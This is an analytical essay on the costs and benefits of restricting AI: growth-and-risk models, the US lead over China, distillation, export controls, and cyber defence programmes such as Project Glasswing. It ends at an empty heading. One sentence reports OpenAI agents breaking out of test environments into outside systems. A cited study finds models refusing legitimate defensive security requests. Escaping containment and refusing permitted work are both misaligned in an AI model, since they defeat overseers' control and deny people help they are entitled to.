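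They start with the hazard rate, which is the chance per year of a catastrophe that ends civilisation for good. In the simplest version it depends only on the level of technology. Inventing nuclear weapons raises it, for example, and better vaccines lower it. The total danger is then a sum over all the levels that humanity passes through:

cumulative risk = sum of (hazard rate at each level × years spent at that level)

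The chance of surviving is e<sup>−cumulative risk</sup>. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year, and is safe afterwards. If the stage lasts 40 years, cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 20 years and the chance is about 90 per cent. If progress stops in the middle of the stage, the danger never ends and a catastrophe is eventually certain.

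In the model, it doesn't matter that faster progress brings the dangerous stage forward, because humanity would have reached that stage anyway, though people living at the time may find the faster pace reckless for this reason. If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so a temporary acceleration makes no difference.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the hazard rate should fall because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their future is worth more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate first rises with technology and later falls, as pollution has done in some accounts of economic growth. The argument requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people get richer. It also requires safety measures to be effective enough that the hazard rate would fall if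 people spent all the proceeds of growth on them.

In their illustrative simulation, the hazard rate today is 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. On the same figures, holding all technology at today's level for ten years and then resuming progress would lower the chance by about 0.65 points. So if a ten-year halt reduced the danger from AI enough to add one point to the chance of survival, it would be worth having even if it stopped progress in everything else.

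The result also depends on speeding everything up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is the technology level, (1 + t)<sup>k</sup>, divided by (1 + t)<sup>2</sup>, where t is time and k sets the speed of progress. If k is 0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If k is 1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Many people who want to restrict AI have a similar worry, that capabilities are advancing quickly while the research and laws that would make them safe are not.

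The result also reverses if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this transition risk, and one example in their slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) is building an AI with unknown but immediate effects. Loss of control would often be a danger of this kind. Suppose developers train ten new models, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is a little under 10 per cent whether they take five years or ten. If hurrying raises the chance to 2 per cent for each model, the total is about 18 per cent. If they stop after five models at 1 per cent each, it is about 5 per cent. When there is only transition risk, stopping is always the safest course.

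Even with transition risk, faster progress can sometimes be safer if a government responds to it with stricter safety measures. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their version of the model exaggerates this effect, because it assumes that a single safety effort can cover several risky projects at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases can do that, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

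Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes their acknowledgement that faster growth raises transition risk if hazards rise more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, the safest rate has an upper limit, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk.

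Other researchers start from different assumptions and get less encouraging results. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a case in which speeding up science by a year adds a year to the time of danger instead of shortening it. The programme that speeds up science then has to cut the annual risk of extinction by about 2 per cent to reduce the risk on balance. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that faster growth raises the chance of extinction in a scenario where advanced AI runs the world and nobody reduces the risks from it.

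In a comment discussed in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman criticised an early version of the model for treating safety policy as a single decision by the whole world. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the model to argue against restricting AI. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter Faster, Please!, presents the model alongside Aschenbrenner's warning that China might reach superintelligence first, but the part of the model in which wealth pays for safety includes no rival countries. Countries in a race may not spend their new wealth on safety, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad enough policy can overturn their result.

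Someone could also reject the goal of maximising the chance that humanity survives indefinitely. If the hazard rate is 0.01 per cent a year, a world that stops there will eventually suffer a catastrophe, but on average only after 10,000 years. Going on might instead carry a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe this century, followed by safety. In the model, going on is better because stopping gives no chance of surviving indefinitely. A person who cares mostly about the next few centuries would prefer to stop.

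Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result "is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies". In their model, strict regulation is one of the main reasons the danger eventually falls, and faster growth helps partly because it brings that regulation sooner. They recommend well-targeted risk-reduction measures that do little to slow general progress. A limit on releasing one dangerous model could qualify, while a cap on all computing research probably couldn't.

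## Does restricting AI hand the lead to rivals?

Critics who mention rivals argue that if one country restricts its AI developers and another does not, the second will catch up and eventually have the best models. In nearly every version of this argument, the first country is the United States and the second is China.

Each step in this argument can be true but weak. A restriction might slow American developers by three days or by a year. Chinese developers might carry on at the same speed, or they might slow down too, because they learn so much from American models. The United States might also have a large enough lead to stay ahead despite the delay.

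### The size of the lead

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests of what models can do. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap, because it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. The follower might need more than seven months to reach the leader's present level if it has few chips, or less if it can copy the leader.

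The gap also changes over time. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026 that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In late November, after American companies and officials had made copying and chip rental harder, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the gap in September at three to six months and reported that it could grow to about nine.

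All of these comparisons use release dates, which probably understates the American lead. A December 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, which tries to work out how Chinese AI would respond to an American slowdown, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds about two months to the American lead to account for this, a figure it gives as the writer's personal estimate.

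### From chips to months

Much of the American lead comes from computing power. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. The observed gap is about half that, and the institute attributes the 6.5-month difference to distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

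80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the same estimate in terms of chips, saying that distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. These figures are consistent if each doubling of compute is worth about 3.25 months, so that a 16-fold increase (four doublings) is worth 13 months and a fourfold increase (two doublings) is worth 6.5 months.

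Other estimates of the compute ratio are lower. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the shares at 77 and 12 per cent. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2025) uses a ratio of ten. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, uses nine. The last column of the table converts each ratio into months at 3.25 months per doubling, without accounting for distillation.

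| Estimate | What it compares | Ratio | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, in Just Security | Shares of high-end AI compute | 5.3 | 8 months |
| RAND | Total AI compute of each country | 6.4 | 9 months |
| Parrack | Total AI compute of each country | 9 | 10 months |
| Astral Codex Ten | Total AI compute of each country | 10 | 11 months |
| Institute for Progress, in ChinaTalk | Top American labs and Chinese labs | 16 | 13 months |

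The figures of 9 and 16 most likely differ because the first compares countries and the second compares labs. A national total includes chips that serve customers or do work unrelated to frontier models, and the leading labs probably have a larger share of the chips in America than in China. 80,000 Hours quotes the 16 as a ratio between the two countries, although it compares labs. The 16 also includes compute that Chinese labs rent abroad, so it would rise if they lost access to it. The two lowest figures are also the oldest, and Alexander thought the American advantage was growing.

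A threefold difference in the ratio changes the implied lead by only about five months, because the lead grows by a fixed amount each time the ratio doubles. This also limits how much a cut in compute would shorten the lead.

### What a restriction costs the leader

Alexander estimated the cost of the safety rules that American legislators were discussing. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help cause a mass-casualty event, and report the results. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, already run such tests, and he puts their budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year. He assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost of training.

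People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1 per cent of training costs instead. He adds perhaps another 1 per cent for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and checks on chip locations. A country that could train a model ten times as large as its rival's could then train one about 9.8 times as large. At 3.25 months per doubling, this shortens the lead by about three days. Alexander's own estimate is that a tenfold advantage gives a lead of one to two years, which would make the loss about six days at most.

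These are rough guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of 20 or more before such rules set the United States back even two months. Delay is the larger uncertainty, because a developer that has to wait three months for an official to approve a model loses three months even if the tests are cheap.

Alexander is more worried about rules on how people use AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to do yearly assessments and hear appeals. He thinks such rules could discourage small organisations from using AI at all, while China expects to win by using adequate models everywhere. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution likewise said that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Someone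 worried about China might therefore have more reason to oppose a rule about hiring software than one about testing frontier models.

A cap on research compute would shrink the American lead more than testing would. If each doubling of compute adds 3.25 months of lead, American labs that halved their compute would lose 3.25 months, and labs that gave up three-quarters of it would lose 6.5. The larger cut would roughly cancel the lead that remains after distillation, if Chinese labs kept gaining as much from copying as they do now. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute, or on using AI to automate AI research, would erase a chunk of the American lead but probably not all of it.

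Parrack reaches a similar conclusion from the speed of research. He estimates that one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once, and more AI systems to help with them, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He therefore expects the advantage to make research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of 3.5, when the two labs' models are equally capable. If the same relation holds, an American lab that capped its research at twice the Chinese lab's compute would still work about 1.4 times as fast, and would have over two-fifths of its compute left for safety, security or customers.

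The ratio of 3.5 is hard to reconcile with the institute's 16, unless Parrack's Chinese lab is unusually well supplied. The ratio also depends on China's chips staying spread among many companies. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for at least one lab to match the Americans. It judged that China could already do so when the biggest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, though it expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030. If Parrack's Chinese lab has less than about two-sevenths of China's AI chips, a project that pooled them all would have more compute than the leading American lab. Pooling would leave Chinese hospitals, factories and armed forces with very little compute to run AI on, but it would make an American cap much riskier, especially if American companies could not pool their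 chips as well.

Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow a lab down at all. In 2026 OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release after its agents broke out of their test environments and into outside systems. A steadier lab might plausibly have avoided some of this, but it could also have had the same accidents later.

A long halt by one country would not be safe under any of these estimates. If American labs stopped and Chinese labs continued at their present speed, the observed lead would last less than a year.

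### Whether the follower slows down too

Chinese labs may be unable to keep up their present speed without new American models to learn from. They can do this learning through distillation, which Toner (2026) describes in testimony to a Senate committee as prompting one model to produce training data for another. American labs have no stronger models to learn from, so they increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and developers reinforce what works. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, such techniques take more than half of American firms' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A Chinese developer can skip much of this work by training on the solutions that American models produce.

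Distillation can greatly improve a small model. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained a small model on 800,000 examples that its own strongest model had produced, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. Matching a frontier model takes far more data, but some developers are collecting it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had gathered more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

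ChinaTalk thinks "drafting" is a better word for what Chinese labs do, after the racing cyclist who saves energy by riding behind another rider. These labs can also try methods that American labs have already shown to work, buy last year's training data at a fraction of the price, or steal secrets. Followers can catch up quickly without theft. Epoch AI points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

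If American labs spent six more months testing each new model before releasing it, Chinese labs would have to wait six more months to copy it. ChinaTalk argues that if copying is worth about six months to Chinese labs, the balance between the countries might hardly change, and the true American lead might even grow. The published gap would shrink at first, because Epoch AI and others measure it by release dates, and newspapers would probably report that China was catching up.

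A cap on research would also leave Chinese labs with less to copy eventually, but only because American labs would make less progress.

The reassuring part of this argument depends on the 6.5-month figure, and the evidence for it is thin. The institute calibrated it partly on DeepSeek's own experiments. Hindustan Times quotes the researcher Saif Khan saying the gap could almost double without distillation, but Khan has also worked with the institute, so his estimate is hardly independent. Chinese companies may have made up some of the difference by being more efficient. Moonshot, one of the firms that Anthropic has accused, says the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from a new architecture. ChinaTalk doubts that labs with few chips would find such improvements faster than labs with many, because more chips allow more experiments. If ChinaTalk is wrong, Chinese labs would slow down less than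 it expects.

Someone who wants to slow American AI might hope both that China is far behind and that it will slow down when America does, but these hopes are in tension. If American companies completely stopped Chinese labs from distilling their models, the lead might grow towards 13 months, but a Chinese lab that no longer copied American models would have no reason to slow down when the American companies did. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, told his staff in July 2026 that they would not use distillation, because it would help them close the gap but make it hard to get in front. He accepted that this was leaving ByteDance further behind for now.

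American companies are trying hard to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the measures might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. It expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk describes a grey market of resellers in China who offer access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign servers, and some of them sell their customers' conversations as training data.

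### Coding, research and stolen models

The average gap may be a poor guide to the most dangerous abilities. Hiding a model's reasoning protects it well from copying on a mathematics problem with a one-number answer. But a programming model has to show customers the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a Chinese developer can check copied code by running it. ChinaTalk lists evidence that Chinese labs have copied most in programming and are closest to the Americans there. In a set of copying campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, the Chinese company MiniMax, which concentrated on programming, accounted for about 13 million of 16 million exchanges. Kimi K3 topped a widely watched coding leaderboard in July.

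Programming matters more than most abilities because AI research consists largely of writing software. A model that can program alone may help to build its successor. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that wants the government to act against distillation, warns that Chinese developers are securing gains just as AI is about to speed up AI research. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth five years of research at today's pace, so a delay that seems trivial now could decide which country leads.

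This is the best reason to distrust estimates based on past progress. But it also strengthens the case for restriction, because a lab that makes five years of progress in six months has very little time to notice that something is wrong. The follower might not gain the advantage either. Chinese researchers told Hindustan Times that AI which builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation will not have. Parrack's argument supports this, since access to chips matters more as AI does more of the research.

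Weak security at AI labs is a problem for both supporters and opponents of restriction. Parrack cites RAND's finding that the frontier labs are not on course to protect themselves against a hostile state. If Chinese spies can copy a model's weights, a lead of many months in capability could disappear overnight. Spies could steal unreleased models too, so delaying releases would not preserve the lead unless the labs also guarded their weights. But a lead that spies can take at any time is also a poor reason to hurry, and Parrack thinks a slower pace would give labs time to secure themselves.

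The size of the lead a country needs depends on its purpose. In Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman says that having the best model matters a great deal in cybersecurity and military espionage. He thinks the wider economy depends much more on how people use AI in their jobs. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer, and she concludes that in practice officials want the largest lead possible. If no lead is large enough, the objection to restricting AI no longer depends on evidence about China.

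She also argues that China's best-known advantages would help it little during a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but cannot turn it into AI compute without advanced chips. China's advantage in talent is smaller than people suppose, because 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025.

### Limits on the rival

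The United States can also protect its lead by restricting China. Since 2019 the American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and since December 2024 American rules have also barred sales of the fast memory that AI chips need. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. In 2026 only about 16 per cent of the AI chips from Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, used Chinese-made memory.

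Even so, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Chinese firms have bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just below the legal limits. Smugglers have brought in other chips, in one case labeled as an invented brand. Renting chips is the biggest channel. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so they could train a model on chips they had rented there and take it home.

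Enforcement seems to work when governments attempt it. After Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government required export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. On 19 November 2026 a new American rule began to require licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this rented compute entirely. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was already late with its next large model, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. Both claims come from anonymous sources.

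Chan, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the safeguards against distillation to slow the refinement of existing models soon, and the limits on rented compute to delay the long training runs that produce entirely new ones.

Export controls create countervailing risks by giving China a reason to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. When Washington approved sales of one powerful Nvidia chip in January 2026, Beijing told its companies to hold off, to protect its own chipmakers. Z.AI and DeepSeek are now working with Huawei to train on its processors, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether this works at scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Chinese chipmakers still to be behind in 2027 and 2028. If AI begins to do most AI research in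 those years, as the group forecasts, the controls need only work for a short time. A Brookings article starts from the forecast that superintelligence is not near, and finds the case for controls weaker. It notes that Z.AI trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Chinese chips, though the reported delay to Z.AI's next model suggests that the company still wants foreign ones.

Anyone who believes that every month of lead counts has reason to support these controls, because they slow the rival without slowing American research. The controls also make an American slowdown less dangerous. Anthropic is among those who want them tightened.

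### Acting alone or together

So far the argument has assumed that China does nothing. If both countries accept the same limit and keep to it, the gap should not close. Alexander points out that most people who want a complete pause want a mutual one, and that the campaign group Pause AI primarily asks for an international treaty. The foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands argues in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) that a country thinking of slowing down needs to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return. ChinaTalk is more optimistic about acting alone, and says its estimates strengthen the case for American regulation even without an agreement.

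Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese leaders have loosened control of AI when they felt behind and tightened it when they felt strong. They relaxed rules to help Chinese companies catch up after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, then promised new laws after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. If this pattern holds, an American slowdown that let China catch up might lead Beijing to regulate more, while export controls that made it feel vulnerable might lead it to regulate less. But the controls Beijing favours are largely ideological, and having to censor a chatbot doesn't stop a lab from training a more capable model. Singer and Sheehan also warn that Beijing is now harder to predict, because a weak economy pushes it to loosen control while its new confidence pushes it to tighten.

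A dangerous model could change Beijing's calculations. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding ways into computer systems, led the White House to set up what amounts to compulsory approval of frontier models. It asks whether Beijing will react the same way when a Chinese lab builds something similar. If it does, the rival against which the United States judged its own restrictions will have been holding back too.

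### Displacement within a country

Some critics also object that restriction helps the wrong companies within a country. Some argue that a freeze entrenches the largest developers because smaller ones can no longer overtake them, and others that it moves work from careful developers to careless ones.

Whether a rule entrenches large companies depends on how legislators write it. A test that costs $25 million adds a thousandth to the cost of a $25 billion training run but half to the cost of a $50 million one, so requiring it of every developer would protect the largest. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this by covering only the largest developers. A ceiling on capability would tend to help smaller companies, which could catch up while the leaders waited. But research quotas proportional to each company's existing compute would preserve the present ranking, and licences granted only to companies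 with a long record could do the same.

The comparison also has to start from today's market, where few companies can afford to train a frontier model. A rule increases concentration only if it keeps out a company that would otherwise have entered. This risk is greater for rules on the use of AI, a market that still has many small firms. Alexander worries that under laws like Colorado's, a single company with good lawyers could become the accepted standard in its field, because customers would be afraid to choose anyone else.

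The claim about careless developers is strongest when a restriction is voluntary. Furman observes that people can switch between ChatGPT and Claude quite easily, so a company that holds back a model may lose customers to one that does not within weeks. A rule that binds every developer in the country removes this problem among domestic developers, though customers could still switch to foreign models. ChinaTalk expects delayed releases to hurt American labs, but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese ones.

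In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that a good rule should not systematically disadvantage more cautious labs and countries, or create a regulator whose powers could end up serving a few companies. If automated research becomes dangerous enough to justify limiting its pace, they would have the government reward companies for moving resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. A company that made this shift would have less reason to fear a careless competitor, since the reward would cover some of what it gave up.

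## Does restricting AI hold back defences?

Critics of restriction also say that a country can keep its lead and still be less safe, because its hospitals, banks and software companies have to wait for tools that would protect them. This objection draws on political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's distinction in *Searching for Safety* (1988) between anticipation, which means predicting a harm and preventing it, and resilience, the capacity to cope with harm after it appears. In a passage that the blog marhar (2007) quotes, Wildavsky describes forbidding the sale of a drug as anticipation and an industry that can invent drugs for new diseases as a source of resilience.

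Anticipation works only if someone knows what will happen, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience needs less foresight, but Wildavsky and Wildavsky say in *Risk and Safety* that it takes a large stock of resources with many uses, such as knowledge, wealth and energy. A government that bans a technology because of one danger may therefore leave people with fewer resources for dealing with dangers that nobody predicted.

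Wildavsky wanted a balance between preventing harm and relying on resilience. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident, he argued in *Trial Without Error* (1979) that people learn by making mistakes and correcting them, but that leaving everything to resilience would overload their ability to respond. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, and he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

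The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued for resilience in AI policy. Opponents of restriction often add that attackers will get capable models anyway, from a careless developer, a foreign lab or a thief, so the limits fall on defenders, who obey the rules.

How much restricting AI holds back defences depends on how long attackers must wait for comparable AI. In a hypothetical case, a developer has a model that finds software flaws, and criminals will get a rival's similar model in month 8. Defenders need five months with such a model to find the flaws, fix them and install the fixes.

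| Policy | Defenders get a model | Attackers get a model | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone, without safeguards | Month 0 | Month 0 | None |
| Access for defenders only | Month 0 | Month 8 | 8 months |
| Six-month halt, rivals carry on | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Six-month halt, rivals slow down equally | Month 6 | Month 14 | 8 months |

Defenders finish in time only under the second and fourth policies. A halt hurts them if rivals carry on, as the objection predicts, but they do worst under the first policy, which has no restrictions.

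### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried something close to the second policy. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. It therefore kept the model from the public and gave it to selected organisations to use on their own software and on open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as a head start for defenders. The named partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

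The best-known result came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, claims that the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in April than in all of 2025, and almost 20 times that year's monthly average. HEAL Security's *Mozilla Patches 423 Firefox 0-Day Vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos* (2026) gives the figures as 423 bugs in April and about 21 in an average month.

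VPNCentral's *Mozilla Fixed 423 Firefox Security Bugs in April* attributes 271 of the bugs to the main batch found by Mythos Preview, 41 to outside reports and 111 to other work inside Mozilla. That last group included more finds by Mythos Preview, along with finds by other AI models and older methods. Without the main batch, Mozilla would still have fixed 152 bugs, about seven times its usual number, so some of the increase probably didn't depend on the restricted model.

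Many of the 271 vulnerabilities were probably minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that the official advisory credited Claude with only three publicly catalogued flaws. It also reports that Mozilla thought an elite human researcher could have found all 271, so the gain was in speed. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* points out that Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale, had found 22 bugs in an earlier version of Firefox. Mozilla's technology chief, Bobby Holley, concluded that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can at last find them all. If he is right, even a short head start for defenders could have lasting value, at least for code that developers have stopped changing.

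*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides evidence from beyond one browser. It compares 13 large American firms in the programme with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, adding about 36 per firm each month. The increase was greatest for the most severe flaws, and the firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

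The result is weaker when the comparison group is 26 large non-Chinese firms that were outside the programme at first. On that comparison, disclosures rose by about 40 per cent and the estimate is much less certain, though it covers only the first two months. Chinese firms also differ from American ones in size and in the disclosure rules they follow. I trust the direction of Mosk's main result more than its size.

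Mosk found no sign that attackers used the additional flaws. The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but mainly because the firms were disclosing so many more. The number exploited did not change, but exploitation is so rare that he could rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. Defenders clearly found more flaws, but nobody has yet shown that attackers succeeded less often. Mosk suggests that any drop in successful attacks would come later, because attackers had developed most of that summer's attacks before the programme began.

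The security specialist Bruce Schneier was more sceptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. Government tests that Mosk cites contradict his first claim. On one of them, Mythos Preview scored 57, against 41 for OpenAI's strongest public model and 21 for a leading Chinese one. Schneier also complained that partners had fixed almost none of the flaws they found, and later figures support this claim for open-source software.

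### Two versions of one model

A developer can also release a model to everyone and limit only its dangerous abilities. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cyber capability under its safety framework. According to OpenAI's announcement, the public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to expand access and loosen the safeguards through its Daybreak programme. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

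This gives ordinary customers the rest of the model at once, but it depends on software that can tell attackers from defenders, who often ask for the same thing. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tests this on 2,390 real examples from an American student network-defence competition. Models refused defensive requests containing security-related keywords 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. They refused 44 per cent of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off ways into it). Telling the model that the user had permission made refusals more likely.

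These results support the claim that limits affect defenders, though these were limits the companies set themselves rather than legal ones. They are also a reason to check who the user is instead of guessing from the request. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a public release of Mythos-level abilities.

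### Vaccines take longer than patches

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but health workers have to protect people one at a time, and only after trials have shown that the protection is safe. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Cases of a disease that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days.

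An AI model that designs vaccines faster would shorten a step that took Moderna only days. AI might also speed up trials and manufacturing, but a person who deliberately spreads a disease needs neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert review, cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence, but attackers' ability to skip trials and manufacturing also suggests that they have an advantage.

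The resilience objection is weaker in biology than in cyber security because many defences against a pandemic, such as stocks of masks, better ventilation and testing sewage for new diseases, don't need a frontier model. A rule that stops models from helping people make dangerous pathogens wouldn't hinder these defences. It might hinder vaccine researchers if models refuse them as often as they refuse network defenders, so a regulator would want a way to give verified laboratories access. The objection is much stronger against a halt to all frontier training, which would also slow research into treatments for existing diseases.

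### Open-weight models

A developer cannot check who uses an open-weight model, so neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's would work. Users can also remove the safeguards. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging such models by marginal risk, which is the extra harm people could do with the open model beyond what they could already do with search engines, closed models and other existing tools, given the defences in place.

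Suppose criminals can already download a Chinese model that writes convincing fraudulent emails. An American company that releases an equally good one adds almost nothing to the danger. Forbidding the release would mainly hurt honest users, such as a clinic that wants to run a model on its own computers. But if the American model is far better at attacking computer systems than anything people can already download, the marginal risk is large, and nobody can recall the model once it is released.

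If Chinese developers stay four to seven months behind on cyber tasks and keep publishing their best models, a ban on open American frontier models would delay attackers by only about that long. The delay could still be useful if defenders use it. Anthropic says that Chinese labs seem to be keeping their best models private more often, which would lengthen the delay.

A weakness of the test is that each release changes the comparison for the next one. If ten companies in turn each release a model slightly better at attacks than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, even though together they may have added a great deal. A regulator whose rule binds all ten should compare their releases with a world in which none of them went ahead. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to need, similarly concludes that wide access to weaker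 systems is no reason to let everyone download a frontier one.

How much openness helps defenders also depends on what other tools they have. An open model can help a company that Anthropic excludes or one that cannot afford a commercial service, and nobody can later take the model away.

### Speeding up defences first

In "Existential Risks" (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them, as a way to avoid choosing between faster and slower progress. He called this differential technological development. If people will eventually invent both a new pathogen and a vaccine for it, they are much safer if the vaccine comes first.

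Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, called the idea "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, in his essay "My techno-optimism" (2023). The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". He wanted more work on technologies such as air filtration, vaccines and secure software, which let people protect themselves without depending on a central authority. The idea is compatible with restricting AI. In a follow-up essay in 2025, Buterin considered a temporary cut of 90 to 99 per cent in the world's available compute as a last resort, to give people time to prepare.

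Differential development is easiest when the defence and the danger come from separate research. An engineer can improve air filters without making anyone better at spreading disease. Frontier models are a harder case because one general ability can serve both purposes. Mythos Preview became good at finding flaws through better reasoning about code in general, not through training specifically for that task. A developer could not easily have produced the defensive ability without the offensive one, but Anthropic could control who used the model first.

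Glasswing also fits Buterin's version badly. It speeds up defence, but one company decides which defenders benefit, and most of the partners it named at launch are among the largest firms in America.

### Defenders first, and its limits

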